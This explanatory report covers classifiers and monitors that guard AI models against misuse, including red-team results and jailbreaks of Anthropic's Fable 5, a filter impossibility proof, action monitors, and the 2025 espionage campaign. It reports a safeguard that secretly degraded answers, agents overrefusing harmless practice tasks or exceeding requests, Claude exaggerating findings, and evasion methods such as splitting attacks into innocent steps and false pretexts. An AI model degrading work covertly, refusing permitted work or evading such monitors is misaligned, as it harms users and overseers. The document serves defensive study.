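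An exchange classifier can catch both kinds of disguise. Anthropic tested one by paying red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to try to extract answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced detailed answers to more than five of the eight. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the older pair of classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. But the exchange classifier used about 50% more computing power, because a larger model had to read every answer.

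### Constitutional Classifiers++

The production version reduces the cost by keeping the expensive classifier for the few exchanges that look suspicious. It works in four steps:

1. **Probe.** A linear probe reads the activations that the model computes anyway as it writes. It multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. The system averages this score over neighbouring tokens, the word fragments that models produce, so that one odd word does not set off an alarm.
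2. **Escalation.** If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. Otherwise the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this job, which reads the text itself. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
3. **Combination.** The system computes *z* = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>, where each *z* is a raw score and higher numbers mean more likely harm.
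4. **Decision.** If the combined score is too high, the system blocks the exchange.

Suppose the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −3. The combined score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so with a threshold of zero the exchange goes through even though the probe flagged it. Because the classifier's score can outweigh the probe's, the probe can raise many false alarms without annoying users. Combining the scores also improves accuracy. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, the mistakes of a probe and a text classifier were less similar than those of two text classifiers, and the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either did alone.

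The researchers estimate that a probe for a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model. The whole system uses about one-fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1%.

In December 2025 the company ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version. The new architecture seems to account for little of that drop, and its clearer benefit is that it needs less computation. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own implementation of the older design, it refused only 0.073% of queries, and two intermediate designs refused slightly less than the final one.

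Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system in an estimated 198,000 attempts over 1,736 hours. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. This was the lowest discovery rate of the four designs, but a single discovery is weak evidence. At the rate for the older pair of classifiers, the red-teamers would have found about four vulnerabilities, and at the exchange classifier's rate, about two. A paid programme can also miss attacks. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks (attacks that work on most forbidden questions in a field) against the previous two-stage design, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

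### How many blocks hit real misuse

A flag rate of 0.05% includes correct flags as well as mistaken ones. The share of blocks that hit real misuse depends on three numbers: the proportion of exchanges that are harmful (*p*), the proportion of those that the classifier catches (*d*), and the proportion of harmless exchanges that it blocks by mistake (*f*). The share is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

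Suppose that 1 exchange in 10,000 is harmful, and that the classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and blocks 0.05% of harmless ones. A million exchanges then include 100 harmful ones, of which it blocks 95. It also blocks about 500 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 595 blocks, or 16%, hit real misuse. With the same classifier, the share changes greatly with the amount of misuse:

| Harmful exchanges | Correct blocks per million exchanges | Mistaken blocks per million exchanges | Blocks that hit real misuse |
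|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 500 | 16% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 500 | 2% |

The rates of misuse and detection are invented for illustration. The false positive rate is set to 0.05%, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for all flags, so the false positive rate in their system could be roughly that high at most.

In this example, the classifier stops 95 of every 100 harmful exchanges, but only 16% of the exchanges it blocks are harmful. A single block is therefore weak evidence against the user. A developer that closed accounts after one block would act against the senders of about five harmless requests for every harmful one. Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase the harmful share of blocks only to 17%, whereas cutting false positives by 90% would increase it to 66%.

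False positives are a bigger problem for agents than for chat, because one task can take hundreds of rounds. If each of 300 rounds had an independent 0.05% chance of a mistaken block, about 14% of harmless tasks would be blocked at least once. The true figure would probably be lower, since mistakes tend to cluster in tasks on sensitive subjects, but those are also the tasks where a security engineer or a biologist most needs the agent to continue.

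### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model, with the same weights but different classifiers. It released Claude Fable 5, which has strong classifiers, to everyone. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which lacks some of them, to a small group of security professionals and infrastructure companies. In April Anthropic had limited its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, to the same group because that model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 adds classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's outputs. Another classifier covers work on frontier AI development.

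The cyber classifier follows the same two-stage design as Constitutional Classifiers++. A probe screens all traffic, and a separate model examines what the probe flags. Anthropic weighted the training data toward long tasks that use tools, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

According to the models' system card (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic's apps respond to a block by passing the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and telling the user. Customers who connect their own harness through the API instead get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

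The fallback makes blocks less frustrating for honest users, but malicious users still get some help, though less than before. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to perform about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. That is still a large reduction for the hardest work. Mythos 5 without safeguards turned known Firefox crashes into working attacks in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. For simpler steps of a break-in, Opus 4.8 may be good enough, and then only its own refusals and milder safeguards could stop a malicious user.

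### Tests on offensive agent tasks

In its announcement, Anthropic reported that the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. For this test, the company turned off the fallback, so a flagged request failed. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers, so the result applies to users who ask openly and give up when blocked.

The system card gives a more detailed result from ExploitBench, a benchmark in which an agent tries to build attacks on the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. In Case B, a classifier that took this long to recognise an attack would let the opening steps reach the victim's network, because the developer cannot take back the tool calls it returned in the first 26 turns.

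Several groups also tried to get past the safeguards:

| Tester | System under attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Completed 5% of short cyber tasks, against 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7 |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Two narrow successes in about 100,000 attempts |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | No successes in 2,000 submissions |
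| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One strategy exploited a Firefox flaw, after five days of adapting it to the launch version |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's launch safeguards | Answers to single questions within hours; some multi-step tool use after about two more days; no reliable completion of long tasks |

Most of the announcement's 1,000-plus hours without a universal jailbreak came from the public bounty, which tested Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5. Participants could not use the API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not rewind a conversation after a block. A customer who runs their own harness can do both. The automated attacker could rewind, so its 5% figure is more relevant to Case B, although many of its tasks were simple.

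AISI's interim findings suggest that the classifiers delay experts but don't keep them out. This is close to Anthropic's stated aim. The company expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and it hopes to detect and fix serious jailbreaks before anyone uses them at scale. The value of a few days' delay therefore depends on whether someone notices the repeated attempts.

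### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin" and made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If a jailbreak moves the classifier's boundary only a little, requests inside the margin get through, but the dangerous ones beyond it are still blocked.

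In July Anthropic published the four categories of cyber activity that the classifiers distinguish:

- **Prohibited uses** include ransomware, the theft of data and tampering with logs. The classifiers should block all of these.
- **High-risk dual uses** include breaking into systems and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Security professionals do this work too, but the classifiers should still block it.
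- **Low-risk dual uses** include scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but block a large fraction as part of the margin.
- **Benign uses** include debugging, installing patches and analysing logs. Any block here is likely to be a false positive.

The break-in of Case B belongs in the first two categories, as does much of the work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own systems. The steps can be identical, and the difference is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A classifier can't reliably determine that from the text, so Fable 5 blocks both, and professionals have to apply for verified access to a less restricted version. Intent and authorisation aren't part of the exchange, nor are they part of the sequence of steps that one of Schneider's monitors can check.

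Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure is not comparable with the 0.05% for Constitutional Classifiers++, because a session contains many queries and the new classifiers cover far more subjects. Still, interrupting up to one session in 20 affects many people who have done nothing wrong. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* said Fable's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

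One safeguard that caused particular anger initially made Fable 5 give deliberately worse answers to people working on frontier models, without telling them. Critics objected that this would hinder research in the public interest and that nobody could trust a model that might secretly perform below its ability. The evening after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would openly send such requests to Opus 4.8 instead. This also made mistakes easier to find, because users can notice and report a false positive only if the system tells them about the block.

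### The bypass, the suspension and the return

Some users found the safeguards too strict, but security specialists complained that they were too weak. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) described Fable 5 as the "supposed safe version" and reported that users had bypassed its restriction on cyberattacks within days. Researchers at Amazon also found prompts that made the model identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

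The US government learned of Amazon's report and, on June 12, imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. On June 26, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and the model returned the next day.

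Anthropic replied that the bypass was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it asked could write the demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company said that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work inside the safety margin, and that the other jailbreaks reported so far were similarly minor.

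This is a good answer to whether the bypass gave attackers anything new, but a weaker one to the complaint that the classifier let through something it was set to block. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would flag more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging. The company repeated its view that no one can make a model fully immune to jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

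Anthropic has since narrowed the classifiers so that they block fewer harmless biology requests, while keeping a margin. Fable 5.1, released on September 1, also permits some vulnerability discovery that Fable 5 did not. The current version, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 still share one underlying model.

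Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers block most biology research and high-risk cyber tasks, such as penetration testing and writing exploits. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cyber requests, and the newer Opus 5 answers those on biology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 overall, about 60% fewer for cybersecurity and 40% fewer for biology. Anthropic says that the safeguards are as robust as before. This is plausible, because most blocks are mistakes when misuse is rare, and a developer can remove many of them without letting more misuse through. Confirming it would require new attempts to break the safeguards, not just a count of blocks.

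### Fraud and scams

The subjects Anthropic excludes from its cyber classifiers include purchase automation, general financial crime, and fraud and scams that do not involve malware or some other cyber element. Separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects, and Anthropic does not consider others harmful. The test results for Fable 5's cyber safeguards therefore do not show whether a classifier would stop the fraud in Cases A and C.

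In **Case A**, a dedicated fraud classifier would have little evidence of fraud. "Pay this invoice for $2,500" is an ordinary request to a payment agent, and the tool call that follows is ordinary too. A classifier might detect an odd invoice or an employee who openly describes the scheme. But neither the request nor the answer shows that the supplier exists only on paper, so a list of approved suppliers can work better here than a sophisticated classifier.

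A classifier has a better chance of catching the insider who asked an agent to clean up the firewall logs, because log tampering is on the list of prohibited uses. But it would have to tell tampering from maintenance, and the insider had presented the cleanup as part of a routine patch.

In **Case C**, the user runs the model and would have no reason to install a classifier. If the same person used a commercial model, a fraud classifier could catch openly deceptive messages, but a short message with a phone number may look harmless. A messaging platform could also classify the messages, whichever model wrote them.

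### An impossibility result for filters

Better training and more red-teaming can improve a classifier, but some classifiers have mathematical limits. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a filter that reads each prompt before the model does. The filter runs much faster than the model, has no access to the model's internals, and must let nearly all innocent prompts through. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of malicious prompts that defeat every such filter. The malicious prompts lead the model to produce harmful output, but the filter cannot tell them from the innocent ones.

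The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve, even with many processors working at once. In the best-known kind, the maker chooses two secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, and publishes their product *n* and a number *r*. The solution is the remainder when *r* raised to the power 2<sup>*t*</sup> is divided by *n*. A solver has to start with *r* and square *t* times in a row, taking the remainder each time. The maker knows the primes, so they can take a shortcut by first replacing the exponent with its remainder on division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

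With *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the exponent is 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. Dividing this by 6 × 10 = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the maker can immediately compute the solution as 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. A solver who knows only that *n* = 77 has to square ten times, getting 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. With primes hundreds of digits long and a large *t*, the difference in effort becomes enormous.

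A program that writes prompts uses random numbers to choose its words. In the proof, the malicious source replaces those numbers with a puzzle and a harmful instruction encrypted under the puzzle's solution. Both look random, so the prompt looks like any other. The model recovers the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. The filter runs out of time before it can detect the hidden instruction.

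**Outputs.** Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters that read both the prompt and the answer, even if the filters run longer than the model. The result applies when the harm is hard to compute from the answer, as with a complex business plan whose damage appears only when someone carries it out.

Both results assume that time-lock puzzles exist, which nobody has proved. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted another unproved assumption about computational difficulty, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that a computer has checked the proof and that researchers posted simpler ones within days. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with *n* variables can be satisfied.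 As Chen, Rothblum and colleagues stated it while it was still open, it held that for some ε > 0 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2<sup>ε*n*</sup>.

Refuting the exponential time hypothesis would not undermine the result on filters. Ball and colleagues require a puzzle to resist only attackers whose resources grow polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of the puzzle's size. An algorithm could refute the hypothesis by beating 2<sup>ε*n*</sup> for every ε and still be far slower than polynomial. For example, one that took 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps would need 2<sup>100</sup> steps for 10,000 variables. A proof that P = NP would undermine the result, because it would give polynomial methods for solving the puzzles. Quantum computers would break the puzzle based on primes, but researchers have built others on a problem that may resist them.

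The theorem proves that some models defeat fast external filters, but not that all models do. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived because it searches its prompts for hidden puzzles. They reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a 2016 case in which attackers stole over $60 million on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum through a flaw once considered theoretical. The example is a fair warning against treating a filter as a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often a filter on an ordinary model will fail.

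The result on prompts also does not cover a classifier that can read the model's internals. If a model decodes a hidden instruction, its activations may carry traces of it, and a probe could read those traces without solving the puzzle itself, though no theorem guarantees that it would succeed. Neither result limits safeguards that never have to recognise harm, such as a list of approved suppliers.

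## Monitors that follow actions, sessions and accounts

Unlike classifiers, which check a model's inputs and outputs, action monitors check what the agent does. A monitor may check one command before the harness runs it, all the steps of a session, or everything a customer's agents have done over several months. Wider coverage can reveal more kinds of harm, but it delays the verdict and requires keeping more records about users.

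| Scope | Harm the monitor can recognise | What remains outside its scope |
|---|---|---|
| One action | A step that is harmful by itself, such as deleting a company's backups | The steps before and after it |
| One session | Steps that become harmful in combination | The user's other sessions |
| One account | Campaigns that last for weeks, and harm from repetition | Other accounts the same user holds |
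| Many accounts | One organisation behind customers who seem unrelated | Other developers' models and self-run agents |

In Case B, the break-in, the developer can monitor at all four levels, and the employer in Case A can do the same for its own staff. In Case C, only the user could install a monitor.

### Two standards for judging an action

A monitor can check an action against what the user wants or against a rule about what harms people. The two checks often give the same result, but an action that a malicious user orders always matches what the user wants.

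Claude Code's auto mode uses both standards. According to Anthropic, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder go through without review, and the judge model examines all other tool calls, including shell commands and web requests. It first compares each call with more than 20 default block rules, which cover actions such as mass deletion, sending internal data outside, disabling logs and altering other people's jobs. It then looks for an exception to any matching rule. Finally, it considers whether the user authorised the action, which can decide the outcome.

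Some of these rules protect people other than the user. The insider who had an agent delete firewall logs would probably have triggered one, but he had also authorised the deletion. Anthropic's examples of blocked actions mostly involve vague requests or agents that exceeded a request, such as an agent that deletes branches on a shared server when asked to "clean up old branches". A user who wants the damage has no reason to be vague, so these examples mostly do not cover that case.

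Other features also assume an honest user. Users can edit the block rules and the list of systems that count as their own. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and refers the matter to the user. (If the agent is running unattended, the process simply ends.)

Auto mode is now the default on several Claude Code plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, its classifier targets actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment". A break-in is aimed outside the customer's environment, so auto mode might stop a careless attempt at Case B. However, the customer chooses the mode and can connect the model to a different harness.

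*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Oracle that leaves more of the rules to the operator. Two of its three local checks look for injected instructions in the user's messages and in what the tools return. The third assesses whether the user's intent and the context support an action that would change something. A malicious user's request passes this check for the same reason as in auto mode. The system can also pause a doubtful action until the user confirms it, but a malicious user will confirm it.

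The operator's own rules are more useful against such a user. For each agent, the operator writes a charter that states its role, what it may do and what content it must not send or receive, such as credentials. Separate settings determine which agents may exchange messages. Ordinary code checks the routes and message formats, while a model judges the content. These rules don't depend on what the user wants, so they could restrict the employee in Case A.

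On six benchmarks, MAS-Guard reduced the success rate of attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the model behind the agent. The benchmarks mainly cover injected instructions, compromised agents, privacy leaks and unsafe tool calls, so they provide little evidence of how well MAS-Guard works when a user openly tells their own agent to do harm.

The monitor in *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) relies mainly on fixed rules about dangerous actions. It rewrites disguised shell commands in plain form and compares them with 170 rules. Under such rules, a command that wipes a disk gets the same verdict whether or not the user wants the disk wiped. This is the right standard when users are malicious, but it works only if the harm is recognisable from the command, which it is not in Case A. Yang also assumes that no attacker controls the harness, so the monitor does not cover Cases B and C.

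### What auto mode's test results measure

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' real sessions and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Employees had refused these actions at the time, or someone had flagged them afterwards. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of the ordinary calls and let 17% of the overeager actions through.

Two stages produce these figures. The first is a quick filter that gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. By itself, it would block 8.5% of ordinary calls and miss 6.6% of the overeager actions. If the filter flags a call, the judge reviews the same evidence again and reasons about it before deciding. This second stage removes most of the false positives, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the filter had caught.

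The sample of 52 overeager actions is small. If about nine got through, a standard 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The larger problem for judging misuse is that the user wanted none of the 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. With a malicious user, that classification would be correct. The judge could therefore catch far less than 83% of the harmful actions that users explicitly order, but this test did not measure that rate.

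Anthropic also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, and auto mode missed 5.7% of them. These attempts are closer to misuse, but Anthropic does not say whether the simulated user had ordered the transfers.

The 0.4% is also specific to how auto mode handles a block. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds a safer way to continue, so a mistaken block does an honest user little harm. A monitor meant for malicious users has to treat repeated blocks as evidence against the user, so each false positive does more harm.

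### How harmless steps add up to harm

In 2023, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argued in *LLM Censorship* that judging a model's outputs one at a time cannot prevent harm that a user assembles from several of them. If a monitor would permit each piece by itself and the user combines the pieces somewhere else, the harmful result never reaches the monitor. As with permissions, the monitor could prevent that result only by blocking a piece that honest users may also need.

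This is a point of logic, so it does not establish how many harmful projects can be divided this way, or how many users have the skill to put the pieces together. Agents make the problem more serious because they can divide the work and combine the pieces themselves. But if an agent combines the pieces within a session, the problem is easier to detect, because a monitor that covers the whole session can examine that step too.

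**Adding up weak evidence.** A monitor that keeps a record can draw a conclusion from steps that prove little individually. Suppose that 1 session in 10,000 is an attack, and that each of certain steps is twice as likely in an attack as in ordinary programming. If the steps are independent, then after *n* of them the odds of an attack are about 2<sup>*n*</sup> to 10,000:

| Suspicious steps so far | Probability that the session is an attack |
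|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 14 | 62% |
| 20 | 99% |

The numbers are invented, and real evidence would usually accumulate more slowly because some steps tend to occur together. For example, someone who scans a network for any reason is likely to also examine the results. Even in this favourable example, an attack becomes the more likely explanation only at the fourteenth step, after the first 13 have taken effect.

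This calculation fails for authorised penetration testers, because they take the same steps as attackers. The factor of two falls to about one, so a monitor cannot distinguish testers from attackers however many steps it observes.

In Case A, the employer's records might show that one employee keeps requesting payments to a supplier nobody else deals with, but a single fraudulent invoice would not create this pattern.

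### Tests of monitors that track sequences

AgentTrust includes a tracker that records the actions in a session and compares their order with seven known patterns, such as data theft, credential collection and data destruction. For example, an agent might read a file of secrets, encode the contents and send them to a website. Each step occurs in normal work, but the tracker raises the risk rating when it finds all three in that order.

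AgentTrust as a whole gave the right verdict in 95.0% of Yang's 300 test scenarios and in 96.7% of another 630. Yang had revised the rules before the reported run on the larger set and does not present it as a test on unseen cases. Accuracy also combines missed attacks with false positives, and most of the system's parts judge single actions, so these percentages are weak evidence about the tracker. They are even weaker evidence of how it handles malicious users, since Yang designed the system mainly for accidents and common disguises. The tracker's seven patterns also cannot cover every way of dividing up an attack.

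A similar problem arises in auto mode when one agent delegates work to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so whatever it does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the judge when the first agent delegates the task, while the judge can still compare the task with the real user's request. The judge also reviews the second agent's whole history when the work comes back, but by then it can only attach a warning.

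The small live test by Pandey and colleagues gives more direct support for considering steps together, but it also used the user's consent as its standard. The best evidence on users who deliberately spread an attack over many steps comes from developers' investigations of their own customers.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

Case B has already happened on a large scale. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign in which attackers used Claude Code to try to break into the networks of roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

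The attackers selected the targets and made the main decisions. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations per second. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours on a stolen database, and a person spent five to 20 minutes deciding what to take.

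The attackers' software divided each intrusion in the campaign into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing credentials and extracting data, and each task looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and were carrying out defensive tests. Either deception would have been hard to detect from a single request.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. It does not disclose which signals revealed the campaign or how long it had been running. Over the next ten days, the company traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate and worked with the authorities. It also improved its cyber classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

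This is good evidence that a developer can find a campaign by looking beyond individual steps. It is also evidence that detection can come too late for some victims. The bans stopped the accounts from using Claude but could not undo the intrusions. Anthropic found signs that the attackers had already given other teams lasting access to some networks.

Claude's unreliability may have limited the damage. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Better models will remove this protection, as they will the protection provided by phone agents' failures with long menus.

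### Misuse that Anthropic found in 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, the methods of the espionage campaign had spread to criminal groups and individuals acting alone, partly because anyone could download software that organises agents for an attack. Except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities, every case involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, not the more heavily guarded Fable or the Mythos models.

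Several of the cases would have been almost impossible to recognise from a single exchange. A network of fake dating apps used Claude to play invented people, who sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play product, and no exchange showed that customers were paying to talk to people who did not exist. The operators also used other companies' models to make pictures and to suggest replies for paid human workers, so no single developer's models handled the whole operation.

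Another customer ran about 70 fake news websites that seemed independent but led back to one account at a French advertising agency. Rewriting a single news article is fairly harmless, but the full set of requests made the deception clearer, because it included rewriting the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences.

Monitoring accounts is less useful when attackers use stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account, because the monitor would attribute the attacker's activity to the key's owner. A French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys and rotated them, which mixed the attack traffic with the owners' traffic. The hacktivist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. A group of data thieves used one stolen key for about three weeks.

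The attacks had also become faster. One group went from a single stolen login to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigation that takes ten days may still protect later victims, but only an automatic response could have interrupted that break-in.

Developers sometimes discover misuse through tips from outsiders. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators. In October, OpenAI banned Russian and Iranian accounts that were running influence campaigns. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, in which they described their deceptions and sometimes took credit for events they had not caused. OpenAI learned more about the campaign's purpose from those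 reports than it would have from the propaganda alone, though it had to check their claims against other sources.

### Account bans and their limits

A ban stops one account from making further requests. Anthropic has studied 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after finding them through automated safeguards and investigations. Bans are therefore routine, but we can't tell from this count how many were mistakes, or what share of malicious users Anthropic catches, since nobody knows how many it missed.

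Users with enough money can replace banned accounts. In 2026 Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, which was using Claude's answers to train its own models. The traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them so that it can act against them all at once. When it detects signs of abuse, it can also require users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail.

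Identity checks make new accounts harder to open, but criminals can get past them. In the same report, Anthropic describes a criminal group that used automation to pass the identity checks of financial exchanges and online marketplaces, then kept the verified accounts for later use. When an attacker is using a stolen key, cancelling the key is usually better than closing the account, which would punish the customer it was stolen from.

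Some users switch to other models when safeguards block them. Anthropic reports that researchers at Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities after its safeguards interfered, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's model because they considered those less well protected. Developers can make such switching less common by sharing what they find. Anthropic told other AI companies about the dating apps, and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded review.

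### Keeping records and the cost to privacy

A monitor can connect requests made weeks apart only if it has records of the earlier ones. Many business customers prefer that the developer store nothing, and some have zero data retention agreements. A classifier can still screen their exchanges as they happen, but without records, investigators cannot reconstruct a campaign or check whether an alarm was justified.

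The records can be very sensitive, both for the customer who created them and for other people. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, had been forwarding some of their own users' requests to Claude, apparently without telling them. The requests included working passwords, a technology company's internal plans and surveillance footage of an individual. Anthropic's investigators could examine what these users had written, even though the users had not chosen Anthropic. The investigation exposed a serious abuse, but it also showed how much a developer can learn by reviewing retained conversations.

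For cyber work, Anthropic is preparing a compromise called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. The evidence would remain available without Anthropic keeping it permanently. How well this works against a dishonest organisation will depend on whether it can withhold or delete the records.

Regulation leaves much of this balance to the companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the EU's AI Act contains relatively little on the malicious misuse of agents, although the code of practice for general-purpose models requires extensive preventive measures.

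### Verified access for security professionals

Monitors that detect attacks, such as Fable 5's classifiers, also stop authorised penetration testers. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) explain in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* that an agent can't tell these testers from attackers itself, because it has no reliable way to check a user's claim to be the target's security engineer. Refusing all tests on real systems would make the agent useless to professionals, but it would help criminals if it believed every such claim.

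In their experiments, agents refused some harmless tasks and accepted some they should have refused. In one test, eight models were told to attack harmless demonstration servers that appeared under the addresses of real websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every time, although the servers were obviously made for practice. In a more realistic test, the researchers inserted vulnerable pages into copies of real government, healthcare, power and transport sites served through their own equipment. The agents should have refused to attack these, but six of the eight models refused in at most 5% of runs. An agent first investigated what kind of system it was dealing with and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

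The models themselves made these refusals, but an external monitor with the same information would face the same difficulty. Jones and colleagues propose that agents always refuse to attack critical infrastructure and always agree to work on obvious practice targets. A monitor could enforce this rule when it can identify the target. They say that most security work falls between these two categories, where the right response depends on context.

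Developers can base trust on the customer rather than the individual request. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company expanded in October 2026, gives approved applicants models with fewer blocking classifiers. It has three levels: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Applicants must supply details for verification, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days. It reviews applications for the highest level with the US government.

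Monitoring continues after approval. Participants must still follow the usage policy, Anthropic may withdraw their access, and they must normally let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption from retention for the Fable or Mythos models may keep it. Amazon's Bedrock service does not yet support human review of safety alerts, so Anthropic offers the programme there only to customers with such an exemption. The exemption is awkward because customers with the most capable cyber models may be among those whose past activity is hardest to examine.

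Approved accounts are also attractive to thieves, so from December 15, 2026, even the basic level will require a phishing-resistant login method, and its members will no longer be able to use API keys. Until then, their keys expire every seven days. With that limit, the thieves who used one stolen key for three weeks would have needed at least three keys.

The burden falls unevenly on honest users. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest level. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and it may turn down applicants because of the legal environment they operate in. Ordinary approval covers only work on an organisation's own systems, so penetration testers, who typically test clients' networks, need separate approval for that service.

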